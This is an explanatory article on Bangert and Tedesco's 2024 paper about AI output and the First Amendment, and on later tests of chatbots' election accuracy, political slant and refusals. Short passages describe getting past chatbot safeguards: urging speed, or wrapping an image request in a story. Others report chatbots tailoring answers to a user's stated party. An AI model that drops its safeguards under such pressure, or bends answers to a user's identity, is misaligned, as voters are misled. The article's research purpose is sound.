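# Jeremy Tedesco's Report "The Ghost in the Machine" on AI Chatbots and Election Information

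## The report, its authors and the election year behind it

*The Ghost in the Machine* is a 2024 legal paper by Ryan Bangert and Jeremy Tedesco, two attorneys at Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a conservative Christian legal organisation in the United States. The paper is about how far the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, extends to text, images and sound that software produces on request. The most familiar example is the chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in conversation using a language model that a company has trained on large amounts of text.

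The authors presented the paper on a panel about election integrity four weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The accounts of the paper from that autumn describe an argument about constitutional law. None mentions a test of what chatbots tell voters about candidates and polling places, though the setting suggests such a study. Tedesco may have put his name to another report with the same short title that includes such a test, but these accounts contain no evidence of one.

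### A law paper from a symposium

The fullest record of the paper is in the Federalist Society's *The Future of Law in an AI World* (2024), the programme of a symposium held in Washington on 8 October 2024. The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, had invited work on AI and the law "grounded in conservative legal principles", and the winning authors were to present their papers at the symposium. The programme gives the paper's full title and both authors' names, and summarises it in one sentence as examining generative AI, the *NetChoice* decision and the future of First Amendment limits. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted social media companies' freedom to exclude content.

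The connection to elections comes from the panel, which the organisers called "Ghosts in the Machine? What Does AI Mean for Election Integrity?" It paired Bangert and Tedesco with Bartlett Cleland and Andy Craig of the Joseph Rainey Center for Public Policy, whose paper does concern elections. Cleland and Craig argued that lawmakers should constrain bad uses of AI in elections and stop trying to define and regulate a technology that keeps changing. Communications Daily's *Conservatives Say Heavy AI Rules Will Stifle Speech and Innovation* (2024), a trade-press report on the event, describes Tedesco speaking about judges and AI precedent but includes no finding about any chatbot's answers.

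In its earlier call for papers, also titled *The Future of Law in an AI World*, the society asked for final drafts of 10,000 to 30,000 words by 1 September 2024 and mentioned a possible joint special issue of the *Journal of Legislation* and the *Journal on Emerging Technologies*. It is unclear whether either journal published the paper, and at what length. The paper was in circulation by 18 October, when Allen (2024), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Testing the ‘Bounds of the First Amendment’*, introduced it as new to readers of The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, and presented a podcast with both authors. Bangert used the title again for a talk in September 2025 to the Houston student chapter of The Federalist Society, which announced it under the topic "First Amendment" in *The Ghost in the Machine* (2025).

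Both men are litigators. According to the Federalist Society's biographies, Tedesco was on the team that represented the baker Jack Phillips before the Supreme Court in *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission*, and Bangert held senior posts under the attorneys general of Missouri and Texas before joining Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF). ADF brings and supports cases on religious liberty and free speech, and campaigns against what it regards as censorship by companies. Tedesco now runs its Counter Censorship Task Force. According to ADF's profile *Jeremy Tedesco*, he oversaw the 2022 launch of an index that scores corporations on their respect for free speech and religious freedom.

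ADF has since taken that concern to AI. In March 2025, it filed a records request with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, for documents that mention "misinformation" and similar terms, as Allen reported in *Did Biden Admin Use AI to Censor Speech?* (2025). ADF suspected that officials had pressured developers to silence conservative viewpoints, and made this explicit in the headline of its own announcement, *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers*. The request proves nothing about how any chatbot behaves, but it does show that the authors' employer approaches the subject as an advocate.

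### How a chatbot arrives at a political answer

Bangert gave a short, adequate explanation of the technology on the podcast. Allen quotes him as saying that generative AI takes in "petabytes of information" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) to learn how language works, and "then it predicts what comes next". A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. During training, a computer adjusts the model's many billions of internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to the words people wrote.

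The model follows this procedure without looking up any facts. If the training text gives a voter registration deadline often and consistently, the model will probably reproduce it. If the text says little about the deadline, or the state has since changed it, the model can give a wrong date as fluently as a right one. Likewise, if most of the text on a disputed political question favors one side, the most likely continuation tends to favor that side too. Because the model picks among likely words, it can also answer the same question differently each time.

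In a second round of training, the company has people compare alternative answers and say which they prefer, then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. These ratings make a chatbot more useful and more polite. They also reflect the judgment of the raters, and of the people who wrote their instructions, about which answers to political questions are fair, are offensive or go too far.

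Company rules also shape chatbots' answers, some through training and others through standing instructions or filters around the chatbot. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, reviewed the policies of the leading AI companies and found four ways of handling an election question: put facts from a trusted source into the answer, reply with neutral information, send the user to an outside source, or refuse. The choice depends partly on what the user wants, since questions about where to vote, who is winning and a candidate's record carry different risks. For voting procedures, OpenAI works with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information, while Anthropic's chatbot Claude shows a banner that directs users to the same organisation's TurboVote service. Prem and Kshirsagar describe what the companies have promised but did not test whether the rules work.

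Finally, some chatbots search the web and compose their answers from the pages they retrieve. Searching helps with outdated information, but it makes the answer depend on which pages come up. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) gives an example from Michigan's 4th Congressional District. When NPR reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates there cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site made to look like a local newspaper, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The security firm VisionHeight linked the site to a group of 37 sites that promote mostly Democratic candidates. NPR could not establish who runs them.

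A lopsided answer may therefore come from the training text, the ratings, the rules or the search results, and a user who sees only the answer usually cannot tell which. The source matters to lawyers as well as engineers, because a written company rule is clearly a human choice, while a statistical pattern learned from internet text is much less clearly one. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech in the constitutional sense and users have no speech right to receive it. Bangert made a narrower claim on the podcast, that generative AI is software and so is "not a First Amendment rights-bearing entity", which leaves open what rights the company or the user may have.

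### Errors, refusals, viewpoint bias and slant

Complaints about chatbots and politics often treat several different faults as one. The simplest is the factual error, a checkable statement that is false. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes someone who asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th district and was given deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

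A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines to answer or only refers the user elsewhere. In 2024, the press reported that some chatbots would not say who won the 2020 presidential election, a question with a known answer. A refusal contains no false statement, so a test that counts only errors will miss it, even though the user gets no answer.

Viewpoint bias means treating a request or an opinion differently because of the political or moral view it expresses. In his own essay, *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine*, Bangert (2025) cites users' reports that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, censored answers to questions seeking information critical of the Chinese Communist regime. To establish such a bias properly, a tester needs pairs of prompts that are identical except for the candidate, party or view they name. If a chatbot criticises one government but not the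 other in such a pair, the difference lies in the viewpoint. If it declines both requests, its caution may be excessive but favours neither side.

Slant is a measurable tilt in a chatbot's answers towards one political side, and it is easier to see across many answers than in any single one. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, in *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), recounts a Washington Post test in which journalists sorted short answers to more than two dozen political questions as left-wing, right-wing or mixed. OpenAI's model gave a right-wing position once. Slant is different from factual error, such as sending voters of both parties to the wrong polling place, and a chatbot can have either without the other.

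### What people knew in 2024

In March 2024, The Regulatory Review's *Does the First Amendment Protect AI Generated Speech?* reported that experts feared a wave of AI-made misinformation and propaganda before the presidential election. It also reported that members of Congress had proposed bills against such material, and that the First Amendment might be an obstacle to them. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that such fears went beyond the evidence. It also cites a large survey in which 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

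Most of this concerned what people might make with AI, such as a faked recording of a candidate. The answers chatbots gave to voters' questions got less attention, but there was some early evidence about their accuracy. In February 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a research effort that brought together AI specialists and election officials from both parties, put election questions to five language models. Raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Burke (2024), in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, reported the results for the Associated Press a week before Super Tuesday, when 15 states were to hold presidential primaries. According to the same agency story in Fortune (2024), the models tended to direct voters to polling places that did not exist and to base answers on rehashed, dated information. Seth Bluestein, a Republican city commissioner in Philadelphia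 who took part, concluded that chatbots were "not ready for primetime" on election matters.

Including officials among the raters was a strength because they know local rules that a general reader would have to look up. But the raters judged whether answers were correct, and an error such as an invented polling place harms any voter who believes it, regardless of party. The test is good evidence that the models of early 2024 made factual errors. It did not measure viewpoint bias, so it cannot support a charge that chatbots favoured one party.

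A study that summer addressed the partisan question more directly. The Federalist's *How AI Chatbots Are Already Interfering in Elections* (2024), an article in a conservative online magazine, drew on an NBC News report about a new startup that had tested chatbots for accuracy. Its founder, a consultant named Eldredge-Martin, said the study used the same questions for Joe Biden and Donald Trump, a paired-prompt approach. The Federalist emphasised his history of helping to elect Democrats, while he called the startup independent and nonpartisan. When the testers repeated their questions, the rate of correct answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro rose to 67 per cent the second time and eventually fell to 63. Because accuracy can vary between rounds, questions need to be repeated before anyone reads much into a gap between two candidates.

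Google objected that the answers could only have come through its paid API, which programmers use to send questions directly to a model, and that the general public did not use Gemini that way. The objection has some force, because a model reached through an API may lack the company rules and web search that shape answers in the public product, and its error rate may differ from what an ordinary voter would see. The errors still matter, though, since other companies build their own products on such APIs.

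By the time Bangert and Tedesco presented their paper, the alarm had subsided somewhat. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted on 17 October that few deepfakes had had the effect observers feared and that people treated most of them more like memes than like evidence. Legislative activity had not slowed, however. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a speaker at the symposium, counted more than 700 AI-related bills in the states, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a ban on AI in campaign material could eliminate political parody, as Communications Daily reported. The dispute at the symposium was over how far government may regulate what people and companies do with AI.

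## What the report claims and the evidence it gives

Bangert, Tedesco's co-author, explained his reasoning more fully in his March 2025 essay, which, like the paper, covers generative AI and the *NetChoice* decision. Tedesco did not co-sign the essay, and parts of it deal with events after October 2024, so it is a better guide to Bangert's thinking than to the paper's contents.

The essay is about who is responsible for an AI system's output and what government may do about it. Like the accounts of the paper, it reports no test of chatbots' answers to voters.

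### Software without rights of its own

According to Allen, Bangert starts from the premise that generative AI has no free-speech rights of its own. Any constitutional protection for a chatbot's answer must therefore come from a person or company connected with it.

The claim would be equally true whether the chatbot was fair or heavily slanted. It matters because it raises the question of how closely an output must follow a person's choice before the Constitution protects it.

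### From social media feeds to chatbots

Bangert looks to *NetChoice* for an answer. Two federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether a social media company speaks when it sorts other people's posts. The Eleventh Circuit said that a platform that removes or demotes a post makes a judgment based on its own views about what is worth publishing. The Fifth Circuit thought platforms exercise "virtually no editorial control or judgment" over most of what they carry.

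Both sides could cite older Supreme Court cases. The Court had protected a newspaper editor's choice of articles, a cable company's choice of channels and a parade organiser's choice of marchers. It had not given the same protection to a campus that excluded military recruiters from a job fair, or to a private shopping mall that excluded solicitors. In 2024 a majority of the justices treated the major platforms' curated feeds like the newspaper and the parade, and concluded that a state has no valid interest in "changing the balance of speech" that a platform offers.

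Bangert is more interested in the doubts that some justices expressed separately. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, noted that programmers often cannot explain their models' decisions, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority, imagined platform owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide what is hateful. She wondered whether a person had then chosen to reject a particular point of view. Bangert concludes from these opinions that the First Amendment protects editorial decisions that people direct and algorithms carry out, but may not protect AI decisions "attenuated" from human ones.

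This is a fairly cautious claim about company policy. Alito and Barrett were asking questions, and Bangert himself says that *NetChoice* left the issue unresolved. The justices were also writing about programs that sort posts written by people, whereas a chatbot writes its own text. The essay does not analyze that difference.

The reasoning can still be extended to chatbots. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to answer every question about a candidate's record with a link to an official website. People at the company made that choice, which resembles an editor's decision. Now suppose the chatbot describes one party's candidates more warmly because of patterns in its training text, though nobody at the company intended it to. On Bangert's reading, the company has a weaker claim to protection for this unintended slant. A state law requiring even-handed descriptions of candidates might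 therefore fail if applied to the deliberate rule but have a better chance of being upheld if applied to the slant.

The distinction is harder to apply to human ratings, which bring human judgment into the training even though no rater decided what the chatbot would later say about a particular senator. A court would have to decide whether choosing the raters and writing their instructions is enough to make the output the company's expression. If it is, most of what a commercial chatbot produces could count as the company's expression, and little would be left in the category that Barrett's question raised.

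Weaker protection for AI output would help a legislature force chatbots to treat conservative opinions fairly, but it could equally help one force them to suppress what it called misinformation, which is the outcome ADF fears. Bangert's distinction limits what companies can claim but doesn't settle which government demands would be acceptable.

### Foreign control and the DeepSeek example

The other precedent in Bangert's essay is the TikTok case. Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok or have the app barred from the United States. TikTok argued that the algorithm choosing which videos users see was protected speech because it displayed the company's preferred mix of content. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The justices acknowledged that moderation and filtering decisions shape the feed but found that the law was aimed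 at foreign ownership and at China's access to the data of 170 million American users.

Bangert concludes from the TikTok case that a rule that does not single out any content and has a national-security reason may survive even when it severely limits a platform's ability to speak. The case was decided three months after the symposium, so it cannot have been part of the argument presented there. The ruling also offers limited help to anyone who objects to a chatbot's political answers, because a government that restricted a chatbot over those answers would be regulating content and could not simply rely on the data-collection argument used to uphold the TikTok law.

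Bangert's one example of a chatbot withholding political information is also later than the paper. Users reported censorship in R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025, and Bangert treats this as a warning about foreign governments using AI for censorship and propaganda. The example concerns refusal and viewpoint bias and has no connection with an American election.

Bangert gives no exact prompts, number of attempts or sample replies for these reports, so a reader cannot tell from his account whether anyone tried paired prompts or whether the refusals were consistent.

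Bangert attributes the censorship to "DeepSeek's version" of R1, which limits his observation to the version DeepSeek offered. The model was open source, so other people could run it on their own computers. Censorship by a filter in DeepSeek's service would disappear when someone else ran the model, while censorship learned in training would probably remain. Bangert does not distinguish between the two, although his legal argument depends on how directly a human decision produced the result.

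### Pressure from government

ADF made a records request in March 2025. Bangert told Allen that he wanted to know how federal bodies under President Biden defined misinformation and disinformation, and what "guardrails" they proposed to keep such material from the public. He also sought their communications with the AI Safety Institute's consortium, which he described as 280 industry leaders, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. ADF sent two more requests to the National Science Foundation about its funding of tools that might be used for censorship and its cooperation with organisations that moderate online speech.

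The link between a chatbot's answer and a threat to free speech is easier to follow here. Officials decide that an opinion is misinformation and persuade developers to adopt their definition. The developers build it into training or into the rules around the chatbot, which then declines to express the opinion or steers the user away from it. The user sees what looks like a private company's policy and can't know that government was behind it. The argument is mainly about company policy and only secondarily about refusals. The process could affect an election if the opinion were about a candidate or a voting law, but this extends the argument, since neither Bangert's remarks nor Alliance Defending Freedom's announcement gives an election example.

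The argument does not depend on software having rights. Phil Sechler, who directs ADF's Center for Free Speech, objected in the announcement to private AI tools being "coded with federally compelled speech or information suppression". On that view, the government injures the developer by interfering with its product. Bangert puts more emphasis on the public, whose access to information the government would be limiting. Atkinson and colleagues object that users have no constitutional right to receive a model's output. That objection is a bigger problem for Bangert's version, since Sechler's can rest on the company's freedom alone.

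Bangert cited a Biden executive order, since repealed, as evidence of government interest. The order warned that "irresponsible use" of AI could spread disinformation, and Bangert asked who decides what counts as irresponsible. The question is reasonable, but such a warning is much weaker than an instruction to change a chatbot's answers. Sechler said only that the previous administration "may have been" trying to silence conservative viewpoints.

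The search terms were also broad. They included "bias", which is a technical term in machine learning as well as a political complaint, so a document containing it may have nothing to do with conservatives. To support the suspicion, ADF would need a record of an official asking a developer for a particular change, and some sign that the developer complied. To show that voters were affected, ADF would also have to compare the chatbot's answers before and after the change. Neither Bangert nor Sechler offered such evidence when announcing the requests.

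Bangert's question about who decides also applies to the next administration. He notes in his essay that President Trump's order on AI calls for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Someone in government would have to judge which answers meet that description, and a developer anxious to please could change its chatbot in response. Bangert told Allen that ADF's principle is that the federal government should not use AI to censor or to advance an agenda. Applied consistently, that principle would also cover this kind of pressure.

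For the courts, Bangert recommends patience: they should apply old precedents to AI cautiously and avoid sweeping rules while the technology is young.

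## How far later tests bear the claims out

Since early 2025, academics, journalists and nonprofits have asked chatbots many thousands of political questions and counted the results. None of them investigated whether federal officials had influenced the answers, so their findings neither confirm nor refute ADF's suspicion about pressure on developers. They did test the underlying complaint that chatbots treat conservative opinions worse than liberal ones, and several also checked whether chatbots give voters correct information.

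### Political slant

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. They asked it 200 times to answer a Pew Research Center political quiz as an average American would, with the questions in random order. They then compared its average answers with those of Americans Pew had surveyed. Respondents counted as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less.

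The comparison covers 19 questions, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the researchers fitted a straight line relating GPT-4's average answer on each question to the left-wing respondents' average, the slope was 0.752. For Pew's full sample, it was 0.447. If left-wing Americans' answers to two questions differed by 0.10, GPT-4's typically differed by about 0.075 and the real public's by about 0.045. GPT-4's "average American" therefore answered more like left-wing Americans than the real public did.

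The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only nineteen questions. The standard errors are 0.164 and 0.070, so if the two slopes were independent, the gap between them would be about 1.7 times its standard error, a little short of the usual threshold of 2. The exercise also measures how GPT-4 represents public opinion, which a voter asking about taxes never sees. In a second test, the researchers had GPT-4 write paragraphs on the quiz's themes from average, left-wing and right-wing perspectives, and scored how similar the texts were. On most themes the average version was closer to the left-wing one, but on US military supremacy it was closer to the right-wing one.

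The Washington Post's test of June 2026 used newer models and looked at the answers themselves. According to Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the paper took its questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, sent them through an API and asked for no more than 30 words. A reporter sorted the answers by political position, and the Post also asked every question five times and had another AI model sort those replies. That model agreed with the reporter in 98 per cent of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the percentages:

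| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The percentages fit a set of 30 questions, where each answer counts for about three points, so Claude and Grok differ by a single answer in the left-leaning column. The gap between OpenAI's model and Gemini is far too wide to be explained by one answer. Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced, but they are balanced in different senses. Some of Grok's one-sided answers leaned left and others leaned right, so they partly cancelled out, but a user who asked it a single question would still usually have heard only one side.

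Anthropic objected that people do not normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. OpenAI said that it could not replicate the findings. The length limit is a weakness, since a model with 30 words may drop an argument that it would include in a full answer. But Gemini presented both sides within the same limit, so the limit did not make one-sided answers unavoidable. At the least, the Post showed that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model in the test, nearly always left out the conservative case when it had to be brief, so The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* was right to single it out.

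A year earlier, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had rejected the charge of bias in letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Markey, 2025). He was responding to an order by President Trump that barred federal agencies from buying AI systems with "top-down ideological bias". Markey said it was wrong to believe that chatbots are "woke" and biased against Trump, and he called the effort based on that belief "factually baseless".

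Markey argued that Republicans mistake "fact-based outcomes" for bias, rely on anecdotes, and ignore contrary evidence, such as a Grok post saying that its developer, xAI, had tried to train it to appeal to the right. He also argued that the order would be unconstitutional even if the charge of bias were true, because it uses government contracts to push companies towards particular political views.

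The constitutional argument resembles the one ADF made against the Biden administration, and it holds whether or not chatbots lean left. The factual argument is weaker. The studies in Markey's notes are about social media, including who shares misinformation there, and none measures a chatbot's answers. A chatbot's statement about its own training is also poor evidence, because the model may be repeating what people have written about it. Markey's point about facts applies to some questions. A chatbot that rejects a false story about voting machines shows no slant, even if more conservatives than liberals believe the story. His point applies much less to the Post's questions on wealth taxes or the death penalty, where the answer depends on values as well as facts.

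Markey was denying a bias against Trump in particular, which the Post did not test for. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. From July to November 2024 they questioned 12 models almost daily, asking, among other things, which candidate was the most honest, corrupt or competent. On average the answers linked Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". The two scored about equally on "competent", "ethical" and "trustworthy". The models may have picked up these associations from years of press coverage, and the results do not distinguish that from a preference added later in training.

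To settle the question of slant, testers would have to ask the public versions of the chatbots questions about values, let them answer at their usual length and repeat each question. Raters from both parties would judge the answers without knowing which chatbot gave them. If the one-sided answers largely disappeared, the 30-word limit would probably have caused them. If they remained, OpenAI could not reasonably describe ChatGPT as objective by default. The charge about Trump needs a separate test, with identical questions about him and Democrats in comparable positions.

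### Refusals: viewpoint bias or caution

The companies' written policies that Prem and Kshirsagar compared sort election questions by type, such as voting procedures or live results, rather than by party. This suggests that the companies are cautious about elections in general. But a neutral rule can still affect the parties unevenly, and only paired prompts, which ask the same question about each party, can show whether it does.

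A single pair of matched requests proves very little about bias. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20 per cent of requests at random, whoever they name. A tester sends the same request twice, once about candidate A and once about candidate B. The probability that the chatbot refuses for A and answers for B is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Over ten independent pairs, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^10, or about 82 per cent. A supporter of either candidate could therefore easily find a screenshot of apparent bias in a chatbot that has none.

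Repetition helps because random refusals affect both candidates about equally. The tester sets aside the pairs in which the chatbot treated A and B alike and counts the rest. For the chatbot in the example, 60 pairs would yield about 20 one-sided refusals, each as likely to affect A as B. An 11 to 9 split could easily occur by chance, but a split of at least 15 to 5 against A would do so only about 2 per cent of the time.

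Testers must also send both requests in a pair at about the same time. Cen and colleagues found abrupt shifts in several models' answers on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024. A new version of GPT-4o explained the October shift in that model, but the researchers found no clear cause for the other two. If a tester had asked about Trump before such a shift and about Harris after it, a software change could have looked like favouritism. Answers varied from day to day even when the researchers turned off web access and set the models' randomness to zero.

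When *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably voters saw each candidate, Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump. The reason is unclear. The paper attributes refusals in general to deliberate election safeguards, but acknowledges that something about the candidate or the prompt may also matter. Outdated training may also have played a part, since the related model Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated in one reply to Cen and colleagues that Harris was "not currently the Democratic nominee". It is also hard to say which candidate benefits from such a refusal.

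In 2024, chatbots often avoided comparing the candidates. For every trait that Cen and colleagues asked about, more than 40 per cent of the total score went to "other" or "unsure", which they used as a rough measure of refusal. The share was higher for "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical" than for "popular", "tenacious" and "divisive". This looks like caution, since the models avoided both flattering and unflattering words, but each question covered all the candidates at once and so could not reveal a refusal that protected only one of them. The paper's introduction says the Gemini models refused least, but its detailed results say Perplexity did.

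The same researchers found that users can change the answers by saying who they are. Their dataset of more than 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*) includes the same questions with openings such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The answers of every model they analysed changed to some extent, Gemini 1.0 Pro's the most and GPT-4's generally the least. When a self-described Republican asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put Republican priorities first and mentioned lower costs and consumer choice. For a Democrat, it began with Democrats' support for wider access. Party labels strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, although its answer to a user who gave no identity was slightly closer to the Republican version than to the Democratic one. When two people's screenshots differ, the cause may therefore be what they said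 earlier in the conversation.

The best evidence of viewpoint bias comes from requests for images. Motoki and colleagues asked GPT-4 to create images of the quiz's themes from several political perspectives, and it refused some themes from a right-wing perspective but none from a left-wing one. When the researchers got around the refusals by placing the request inside a story, the resulting images contained nothing apparently offensive, so concern about harmful content does not easily explain the pattern. Still, refusing to draw a political theme is quite different from refusing to answer a voter's question about a candidate.

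In 2026, NPR reporters tested such questions by posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After the reporters said they were in a hurry, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists of matching candidates to both the liberal and the conservative, while Gemini gave none. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* had also found most chatbots' political safeguards easy to get around, with Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 as the exceptions.

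A convincing test of refusals would use several hundred pairs of prompts about comparable candidates, sent together and worded in various ways. If chatbots refused only one prompt in a pair, and those refusals fell mostly on one party's candidates across several races, that would establish viewpoint bias. A roughly even split between the parties would suggest general caution, even if the overall refusal rate was high.

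### Errors compared with slant

Bangert's legal argument is about control over opinions, but a wrong date can also harm a voter. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with questions voters really ask. According to NPR, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Across all subjects, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 per cent a clear error or a misleading claim.

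Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Three-quarters of the clear errors came from Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Roughly a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its testing through the API, where some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had found Claude's API and website responses comparable in a separate internal study. That is the right check, but NPR gives no figures from it. Similar wording would not settle the matter either, because the public version of Claude can show a banner that points voters to TurboVote. A user might see the same wrong date in both versions but get a link to the correct date only in the public one.

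Companies made similar objections to the AI Democracy Projects' test in 2024. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reports that Meta said the testers had used a model for developers. When Meta put the same prompts to its public chatbot, most replies directed users to official sources. Google complained that the testers had reached Gemini through its API and a third-party service, according to Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says*. The gap between API and public chatbot answers may have grown since then. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that by 20 October 2026, registration deadlines and polling locations from Democracy Works were available inside ChatGPT. A test through the API could miss them.

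The public versions that voters use make mistakes too. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten states. They queried five through an API with web search turned on, but typed the questions into Meta's public chatbot by hand because Meta offered no comparable access. Meta's chatbot gave accurate and complete answers to only 61 per cent of ordinary voter questions in English, the lowest share of the six, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The different procedure makes a strict ranking against the other five unfair.

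Across the six models, 12 per cent of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 per cent were unclear or left out something a voter would need. Of the Spanish answers, 18 per cent were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers asked each question only once and chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the national error rate may well be lower. They also asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about topics such as noncitizen voting and voting machines. All six models usually rejected the claims, and none affirmed more than 4 per cent of them.

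Other testers report much higher error rates than IFPG's 5.1 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of election answers in the spring. The figure was almost 40 per cent in a later round with eight models, and AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* adds that the chatbots did worse on voting logistics than on candidates. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center found an error in 32.5 per cent of answers. These figures do not contradict IFPG's, because a long answer with one wrong detail may fail one test and pass another, but they do mean that no single percentage describes how often chatbots are wrong about elections.

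A model can be accurate without being politically balanced. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, with 89 per cent of its English answers accurate and complete, but it was the most one-sided model in the Post's test.

For someone who has already chosen a candidate and needs to know how to vote, error is the larger fault, since a mistaken deadline can keep that person from voting. Slant affected a much larger share of answers in the Post's test, but readers may discount an opinion they recognise as partisan, and the Post did not measure whether anyone changed their vote. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that people in the UK who used chatbots to look into political questions improved their knowledge as much as people who searched the web. That result concerns beliefs about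 politics, however, and local voting deadlines are a harder test.

To compare the effects of wrong voting instructions and one-sided answers directly, researchers would need to assign voters at random to a chatbot, a version of it with balanced political answers, or an official election website. They would then record how many people in each group missed a deadline, had a ballot rejected, or changed their choice of candidate. If wrong instructions kept more people from having their votes counted than one-sided answers led to change candidates, error would be the larger problem for elections. IFPG could address the dispute over APIs by publishing its comparison of the two versions of Claude question by question, including any banners and links that appeared.
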